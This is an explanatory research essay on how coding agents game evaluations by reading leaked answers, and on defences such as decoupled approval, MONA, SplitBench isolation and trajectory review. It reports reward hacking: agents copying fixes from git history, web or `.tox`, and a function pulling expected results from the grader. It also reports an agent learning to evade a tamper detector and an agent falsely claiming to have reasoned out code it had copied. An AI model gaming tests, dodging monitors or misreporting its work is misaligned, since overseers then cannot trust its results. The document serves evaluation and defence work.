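The designs so far protect the reward function itself. Belief-based rewards protect its input by giving it the agent's belief about the state of the world instead of a raw observation. An agent that has stuck pictures of diamonds to its camera lens knows that they are pictures, so it doesn't believe there are more diamonds and gets no extra reward.

Applied to code, this could discourage an agent from faking a result. If the agent knows that its function still miscounts most leap years, a reward for believing that the library works would be low, even though the hard-coded test passes. But an agent that copies the maintainers' fix is right to believe that the library works, so it earns a high reward. Reading the fix may also make it more certain, which could raise the reward further.

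The agent's belief also might not record the copying. Everitt and colleagues describe a belief state as a summary of whatever in the agent's past helps to predict its future observations. Once a patch is in place, its origin makes little difference to how the library will behave. An honest run and a copied one could therefore end in the same belief state, and any reward based on that state would be the same for both.

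### Rewarding steps that a supervisor approves

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses feedback that the agent can corrupt. At each step, a supervisor scores how good an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account, and training raises the probability of actions with high scores. But an action could corrupt its own score. The paper's remedy is to draw two actions independently from the agent's policy, have the agent carry out one, and have the supervisor score the other.

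The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount *c* to the honest score *d*, whichever action the supervisor is asked about. The policy-gradient update is the observed score, *d* + *c*, multiplied by the direction that makes the scored action more likely. Because the agent drew the two actions independently, *c* does not depend on the scored action, so the extra term averages to zero and the expected update is the same as it would be without tampering.

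One experiment tested this in a simulated 3D world where movable blocks store the feedback, so an agent can change its score by pushing them. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes, an agent trained on approval without decoupling in 18%, and one trained on decoupled approval in 6%.

An agent that reads a leaked answer doesn't corrupt anyone's feedback, so the added amount *c* is already zero and decoupling has nothing to remove. Whether training encourages the lookup depends on the supervisor's honest opinion of it, which the theory assumes is accurate. A supervisor who considers searching the full git history sensible engineering will reinforce it.

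Decoupling also fails against what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise only their own score. o3's running-totals function, which took the expected result from the scorer, resembles such an action. A grader has to run the submitted function to score it, and the function fetches the answer whenever it runs, even if the agent took a different action.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a more recent relative of this method, may do better against deliberate searching. It trains each step on an immediate reward that includes a supervisor's estimate of how useful the step will be later, but not on the rewards from later steps. It targets multi-step reward hacks, which need at least two steps to earn the high reward. In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write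 correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. *MONA* prevented this, and the code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

Opening a later commit and then copying it fits the definition of a multi-step hack. If each command counts as a step, the eventual pass would not reinforce the command that opened the commit, and only the supervisor's approval could. A pass earned by copying would therefore no longer teach the model to search for answers. The model could still use an answer already in its context, because writing it down takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a failure of this kind in their experiment, where the model could hard-code the outputs its tests expect.

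The protection also depends on the supervisor judging each step by whether it seems sensible, without looking at the outcome. Multi-step hacking returned when the researchers based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model completed the task. A developer would make the same mistake by valuing a search command according to how often runs containing it passed the tests.

### Ignoring selected effects

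*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a more general method that covers current-reward-function optimization and decoupled approval as special cases. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent gets credit only for effects on its reward that do not pass through that part. To calculate this, the designer scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action.

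In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent that scores its plans as if the person stayed on the path calculates no gain from pushing, so it takes the long way. But if the person falls into the river by accident, this agent takes the short way, because it can still observe and respond to the delicate part of the environment, which here is the person's position.

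If the designer marks a locked grader as delicate, the method changes nothing. The method ignores effects that pass through the grader's parameters, and the agent has no such effects when the grader is locked.

A designer could instead mark the output of the agent's commands as delicate. In the day-count example, the agent would then score the plan of opening the file as if the command had printed nothing. It would expect to make its best guess and earn 0.4, so it would have no incentive to open the file. But the agent also learns about the bug through command output, and if it planned as if every command printed nothing, it would have no reason to read the source code. The designer would have to separate outputs that reveal the answer from outputs that reveal the task, which requires knowing where the leaks are.

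The agent could also still find the answers by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. In their simulation of a recommendation system, even random recommendations shifted users' preferences somewhat. A leaky repository is similarly unstable, since an agent searching the project folder for something else can come across a fixed copy of the code in `build/lib` and would then use it, as the ice-cream agent would.

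### Rewards that depend on how the agent got there

A history-based reward function receives every action and observation in a run, so it could distinguish two runs that end with identical code if the agent printed the later commit in only one of them. This makes it the most promising of Everitt and colleagues' designs for stopping an agent from reading the answers, although they propose it to counter input tampering.

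They claim that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward function exists that avoids the input-tampering problem. The proof is almost trivial, because a function that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy is enough. In the grid, this function would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and stops. They add that this particular function would be useless in practice, since anyone who could write down the policy could program it directly.

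A useful function would have to accept the many honest ways of fixing a bug and reject every way of taking the answer. This is hard to specify because researchers disagree about cases such as listing the full history or recalling a fix from training, and the record of a run does not always show what the agent was looking for.

Mistakes in the function matter most on hard tasks. Suppose an agent passes honestly with probability *p*, always passes if it reads the answer, and gets no reward if a monitor catches it reading. If the monitor catches a fraction *q* of the runs that read the answer, reading earns 1 − *q* on average, which is less than honest work earns only when *q* exceeds 1 − *p*. The monitor has to catch more than 60% of these runs in the day-count example, and more than 95% on a task where honest work succeeds 5% of the time. A larger penalty lowers the threshold. If a caught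 run earns −1, the threshold on the harder task falls to about 48%, but honest runs that the monitor wrongly flags also lose more.

The catch rate may also fall during training. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector on examples of tampering, and it caught all the tampering by a previously unseen agent. They then penalised a new agent whenever the detector fired. That agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. A monitor used in training is in effect a history-based reward, and the Qwen model trained against one could have learned to evade it in the same way.

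### A language model trained against a frozen grader

Developers commonly train coding models against tests that do not change during a run. If the grader is frozen, Θ_t equals Θ_k at every step, so the two sums that distinguish an ordinary agent from a current-reward-function agent are equal. The theory's guarantee against tampering then holds for any agent, because no agent can change the grader. The guarantee therefore adds no protection, and it does not stop an agent from reading the answers.

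The principle matters when the agent can reach the grader. A developer can apply it by scoring each run with a copy of the tests saved before the run, so that the agent can't raise its score by editing the tests.

The analogy with the theory is also loose because the agents in Everitt and colleagues' algorithms are explicit planners, which use a predictive model to compare every possible policy and choose the best one. A language model acquires its behaviour from training data and from rewards on past attempts, and it may follow a habit without comparing the alternatives. Everitt and colleagues say that they address only what the training objective favours, not what a trained model ends up pursuing. Farquhar and colleagues similarly warn that *MONA* removes the incentive for multi-step hacks from training but can't guarantee that the model will not attempt them.

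Knowing what feedback a developer used is not enough to know what the training encouraged. Uesato and colleagues trained two versions of a learning algorithm on the same approval feedback, but only one corrected for how often it asked about each action. That version tampered in 12% of episodes and the other in 19%.

Language models depart from the ideal planner in practice. In Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, each model left the planted answers unopened in more than half of its runs under the original prompt. A planner that maximised only its chance of passing would have opened them whenever it was unsure of its own solution. The theory is therefore a better guide to which behaviour training will reward than to how often a given model will read an answer.

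### The condition that would rule out reading

A guarantee against tampering limits what the agent can gain by changing the grader. Ruling out the use of leaked answers requires a different guarantee, that the agent's choices depend on the hidden answer only through the task itself.

To state this more exactly, let *T* be the task as the agent should see it (the issue text and the repository at the base commit), *H* the hidden answer, and *D* the code that the agent submits. For any two possible answers *h* and *h′*, the condition is

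P(*D* | *T*, do(*H* = *h*)) = P(*D* | *T*, do(*H* = *h′*)).

The term "do" means that someone intervenes to set the answer everywhere the agent might find it, but leaves the task unchanged. The probability distribution of the submitted code should then stay the same. The task is exempt because a good bug report describes the right behaviour, and an agent that could not respond to that description would be useless.

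The formula adapts an idea from research on fairness. *Agent Incentives* describes a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. A decision is counterfactually unfair if changing an applicant's race, along with whatever race influences, would change the decision. *Agent Incentives* says a variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. It proves that, for a single decision, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair exactly when the sensitive attribute has a response incentive. Race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school helps to predict grades, so an accurate model will respond to race even if it isn't told the applicant's race. As a remedy, the paper considers withholding the school from the model.

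The same reasoning applies to a leak. In the day-count example, an agent can earn 1.0 from a locked grader only by returning whatever the file contains, so every optimal policy depends on the hidden answer. Optimizing the test result better cannot remove this dependence, so the designer has to withhold the file or reward something other than the test result.

The intervention has to change every copy of the answer that the agent can read. In an earlier paper on single decisions, Everitt and colleagues find that observing a variable can help an agent even if the variable is correlated with the reward but does not affect it. For example, a newer release in a package cache has no effect on the hidden tests, but it contains the fix because the release and the tests come from the same maintainers. If an evaluator changed only the grader's copy of the answer, an agent that had copied the cached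 release would submit the same code as before and wrongly appear independent of the answer.

In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues ran a test of this kind on loan applications. A model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the text. But when the researchers changed only the nationality and kept the old correct decision, the model's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality.

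An evaluator could similarly change the forgotten 2 to a 3 and see whether the agent's function changes. With a leaked patch, the evaluator could rename a variable and look for the new name in the submission. Agents vary from run to run, so each version would need repeated runs. These tests could also miss some copying. An agent that would have relied on the 2 might ignore the 3 because it contradicts the bug report. An agent might also copy the idea of a patch but use its own variable names.

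Two kinds of behaviour can satisfy the condition and still worry an evaluator. If the intervention covers only files and programs available during the run, a model that recalls the fix from training passes, because the intervention does not change what it memorised. An agent that searches the whole disk for the answer and finds nothing also passes, because its code cannot depend on an answer it never saw.

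## How can the answers be kept from the agent?

To stop an agent's code from depending on the answers, evaluators try to delete every leaked copy and keep the grader's copy where neither the agent nor its code can read it. They can also use tasks whose answers are unpublished, and check the agent's trajectories afterwards for copying.

### Deleting the leaked copies

Git keeps a commit on disk after its references are gone, so an evaluator has to prune the later history or start a new repository. In *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), a study of a code index for coding agents, the researchers delete the fix and all the commits after it before each run, prune the repository, and search the remaining objects for any later commit. If they find one, they cancel the run.

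An audit of 386 trajectories still found five in which the agent had opened an older commit that changed one of the same files as the fix. Deleting these commits would have changed the task. Such commits are often harmless, but they can contain the answer, as in the bluemonday case.

Keeping the answers from an agent requires both clearing the repository's history and blocking the web. In the audit Jain describes, Opus 4.8 found the fix on the web far more often than in the history, so clearing the history does little if the web stays open. Gupta and colleagues found that leftover history raised some models' scores even with the network disabled.

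Even with both routes closed, the fix may be elsewhere on the disk. Endor Labs, a software-security company, reports that in one run an agent copied a fix from an installed copy of the package in `.tox`, a folder created by a Python testing tool.

A program on the disk can also reveal that a fix exists. In one of Jain's examples, the task was based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but the system image was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem, which pushed it towards searching for the fix.

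Evaluators also differ in how they cut off the web. The Center for AI Safety blocks five GitHub addresses in its adapter for SWE-Bench Pro, and warns that its fixes may not be comprehensive. A list of blocked addresses cannot cover every site with a copy of the code, so it is safer to block everything except what a task needs. CAISI does this for cybersecurity evaluations, allowing only package installation and a list of approved sites, and now runs its coding evaluations offline.

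An offline container may not keep the answers from the agent if the model's provider offers web search as a built-in tool, because the search runs on the provider's servers, outside the container's network. Houlamy and colleagues turn these tools off by default.

### Keeping the answers away from the submitted code

The grader still needs the answers when it tests the agent's work. Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs its tests in the container where the agent worked, alongside any files, tools and processes the agent left there. Later versions have changed this, and the newest has a hardened grader.

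DeepSWE runs its tests in a separate container, but it applies the agent's patch there. The test files contain the expected values, so the submitted code runs in the same environment as the answers.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, present a benchmark of 69 long tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps, that also grades in a separate container. While attacking their own graders, they submitted a program that read the expected outputs from a known location on the disk, and it passed 62 of 133 test cases. They now run submitted code as a user without permission to read those files. Harbor, the framework that runs both Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, has added a similar option. In both cases the answers remain in the container, so the protection depends on the file permissions.

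SplitBench, the framework that Houlamy and colleagues built, removes the answers from the test environment. It separates the agent's environment, the test environment and a judge called the Oracle, which holds the answers. For the task in which `"abcdef"[::2]` must return `"ace"`, it works as follows:

1. The agent edits the language's interpreter in its own environment, where it can run any expressions it likes.
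2. When the agent stops, SplitBench copies out the source files it changed, but not test files, compiled files or running programs.
3. SplitBench adds these changes to a fresh copy of the original project and builds the interpreter.
4. In a new test environment with no network access, a small program called an adapter receives the test expressions without the expected values.
5. The adapter runs the interpreter on each expression and returns the results without judging them.
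6. SplitBench checks the format and size of what comes back.
7. The Oracle compares the results with the expected values and decides whether the attempt passes.

If the submitted code searched the adapter's memory, as o3's running-totals function did with its grader, it would find test inputs but no expected results. The code could take over the adapter and send back false results, but it would need to know the correct values to pass the tests. It can't save the inputs for a later run, because SplitBench destroys the test environment after each group of tests.

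### How well SplitBench works

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, and succeeded with 180. Claude Opus 5.5 agents did the work at a median cost of about $10 per task. For each task, one agent rewrote the grading and another looked for ways to break it. Of the other 22 tasks, 14 needed something SplitBench does not support, such as a running service or a speed target.

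They then had two models attempt the tasks and compared SplitBench's verdicts with those of the original graders. The verdicts matched for 1,356 of 1,374 attempts, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 mismatches, the original grader was wrong because it had counted crashed tests as passes. The comparison leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench rejected because of an error in two conversions. Counting them as mismatches would lower the agreement to 98.2%.

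Close agreement shows that the conversions preserved the original tests, including their faults. In a security test, Claude Opus 5.5 was told to pass each task without solving it. In one version, the model had only a description of SplitBench. In the other, it also had the task's grading code, but not the hidden answers.

| Outcome of completed attempts | Description only | Grading code as well |
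|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 117 of 139 (84%) | 126 of 168 (75%) |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed by faking the implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

The last row is good evidence for the design, but the attacks were limited. The attacker made one attempt per task in each version and was instructed not to escape the container or attack SplitBench's network controls. The model's own safeguards also stopped 53 of the 360 attempts.

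The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, which shows how easily an agent could tamper with those graders. SplitBench accepted none, but that was guaranteed, because the researchers admitted a conversion only if it rejected the attacks written against it.

Two of the successful attacks used leaked answers. In a chess task, the attacker with access to the Oracle's code read the expected answer in a comment that the agent reviewing the conversion had missed. In a task about merging changes in Git, the attacker copied the two required files from a folder left in the task's image instead of merging the changes. Houlamy and colleagues count this as a case of weak testing, because the test checked only the files' contents. The attack also shows that moving the grader's answers elsewhere does not remove a stray copy from the image.

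The separation also depends on the containers isolating the agent. Agents in some evaluations have looked for evaluation material outside their sandbox, so evaluators have to secure the sandbox as well as the grader.

### Using tasks without a public answer

An evaluator can also use tasks whose solutions were never in a public project, such as DeepSWE's 113 newly written feature requests. But these tasks and their tests are now public, so an agent with web access may be able to look up the answers, and a model may learn them in training. Original tasks therefore protect a benchmark best while they are new or unpublished.

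Models can produce such tasks in large numbers. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a small coding model on about 1,500 synthetic tasks. Another model wrote each task's problem description, reference patch and hidden tests, starting from a snapshot of a real project. The researchers kept a task only if its new tests failed on the snapshot and passed with the patch. Developers who make training tasks this way do not have to publish the answers, but they still have to keep the reference patches out of the training containers.

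Private code, which Jain favours, protects the answers for longer and lets agents keep using the tools they would use in real work, but outsiders cannot check the tasks. Users found the history leak in SWE-bench partly because its data was public, and CAISI notes that the published trajectories let them later assess its effect. As a compromise, CAISI suggests publishing a representative sample and keeping the rest private.

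When a task has to be public, an evaluator can change the values in its tests. Some tasks in *Multi-step SWE* ask agents to implement standards with public test suites, so an agent could hard-code the expected outputs. Zeng and colleagues therefore also grade the agents' code on altered versions of the tests. In the tests for the Ethereum blockchain, for example, they changed account balances and computation limits, which changed the correct outputs.

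In the calendar task, the evaluator could replace the test dates with 27 February 2028 and 2 March 2028. The correct count would then be 4, so a line that returns 2 for the old dates would no longer help. Changing the test values protects against leaked outputs but not against leaked source code, because a copied gold patch handles any dates and would still pass.

Fresh inputs also help with speed tests. One of Zeng and colleagues' attacks stored the results of an encryption function and returned them whenever an input repeated. This made the function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call.

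Zeng and colleagues scan the agent's files, including inside compressed files, for source code copied from the original project. For the PHP and Ruby tasks, they also compare the structure of the agent's code with the original, which can detect a copy even if the agent has renamed everything. This works when the task is to write a large program independently, but it would be much less useful for a one-line bug fix, because engineers working independently may all write the same line.

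### Reviewing trajectories

An evaluator who can't rule out a leak can look for signs that the agent used one. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models review each trajectory. They receive the run's score, the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and identifies the relevant messages. CAISI reports a case if the average confidence is at least 5.

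Knowing the intended solution made the reviewers more reliable. But for other evaluators to review runs this way, benchmark developers have to distribute the solutions in a form they can use, which creates more copies that could leak. CAISI suggests that developers could share the solutions only on request.

Even an accurate reviewer can produce mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. A reviewer that wrongly flags 2% of honest runs would produce about 50 false alarms over CAISI's 2,490 runs on SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI confirmed only two cases of solution contamination. This is a good reason for people to check the flagged cases, as CAISI did.

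Reviewers also can't rely on the agent's own account. In the `.tox` case, the agent wrote that the installed copy confirmed an implementation it had "reasoned out independently". But Endor Labs found no earlier draft in the trajectory, and the agent had copied the code character for character, including a comment. A reviewer would have to compare the agent's commands with its patch to detect the copying.

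Houlamy and colleagues want trajectory reviews to inform a human decision rather than change a verdict automatically, since an agent could write text that misleads the reviewer. CAISI suggests removing cheating runs by hand if they are rare, but automatically marking them as failures if rule-breaking is common. Human review is better for a published benchmark score, because people can check a few hundred flagged runs. Training may produce too many runs for people to check, so a developer has to accept some errors.

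### Banning commands

A simpler method is to forbid the commands that print a repository's history. The CodeArts Model Team does this in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), a paper on training coding agents with less data. The team disables `git log` and `git show` where the agent's settings allow it. Otherwise, it searches the trajectory after the run and marks a successful run as failed if either command appears.

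The rule is easy to apply and requires no judgment about the agent's intent, but it also fails runs in which the agent didn't cheat. Gupta and colleagues classified every command their agents ran and counted `git log`, like listing a folder, as an ordinary way to get to know a project. Suppose 100 runs pass, 10 of them by copying a later fix with `git show`, and 30 of the others used `git log` for ordinary reasons. The rule would fail all 40, including the 30 in which the agent didn't cheat. If the evaluator had already removed the later commits, nearly all the failures would be false positives.

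The ban also misses some copying. An agent can apply a commit with `git cherry-pick` without printing it first, and the agent in the `.tox` case did not need the history. The ban is a poor substitute for removing the later commits. It is more useful when an evaluator has to use someone else's prebuilt images and cannot clean them.

### What sealing the environment costs

Engineers use a project's history to learn why the code is written as it is, and the web to read documentation. An agent without either has to work from the project's current files, so its score measures a narrower skill. Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow both, because they are meant to test how well an agent uses the context of a real project.

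Blocking web access can also hide part of the task from the agent. The CodeArts Model Team acknowledges that some bug reports contain links or images that the agent then can't open, but considers the risk of leaks more important. CAISI found that agents used the internet mostly to install packages, which an evaluator can often do in advance. In cybersecurity tasks, some agents also used a public database of factored numbers.

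One earlier result suggests that closing the web may make agents only slightly worse at fixing bugs. In the experiments by Ludwig and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash did about equally well with the web closed and with the web open but a rule against looking up answers. If legitimate web use had helped much, the model should have done clearly better with the web open. But this is one model on one benchmark, and the rule may have discouraged some legitimate searches as well.

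SplitBench also limits which skills an evaluator can measure because it does not support speed targets, so it could not fully grade o3's task of writing a fast kernel. It would keep the correct result away from the kernel, but the evaluator would still need a separate, trustworthy way to time the kernel.

Scores are also hard to compare when evaluators seal off the answers to different degrees. CAISI learned from other evaluators' published trajectories that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly state a preferred setting. Gupta and colleagues recommend that evaluators comparing models on SWE-Bench Pro either use cleaned images or state how much of the history was exposed.

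### Recall and weak tests

Running an agent in a container does not remove what its model learned in training. Zeng and colleagues block public network access in 56 of their 69 tasks, but say they cannot rule out memorization because the tasks come from public projects. Changing the test values makes memorized outputs less useful, but a model could still remember the original program's source code.

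Isolation also cannot fix tests that accept incorrect work. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to count the tokens (the units of text a language model reads) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test only checks that the correct number appears somewhere in the file, so SplitBench's attacker passed without a leaked answer by writing every number below ten million.

The attacker exploited weak tests in 34 of the 180 converted tasks. These included 29 of the 68 tasks from Terminal-Bench but only 5 of the 112 from DeepSWE, so the problem depends heavily on how carefully people write the tests. Better tests could close many of these gaps, but not all. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which describes a benchmark of 280 coding tasks, acknowledges that no benchmark based on running tests can stop a program from treating particular inputs as special cases. Keeping the test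 inputs secret makes this harder, because the agent has to guess which inputs to handle.
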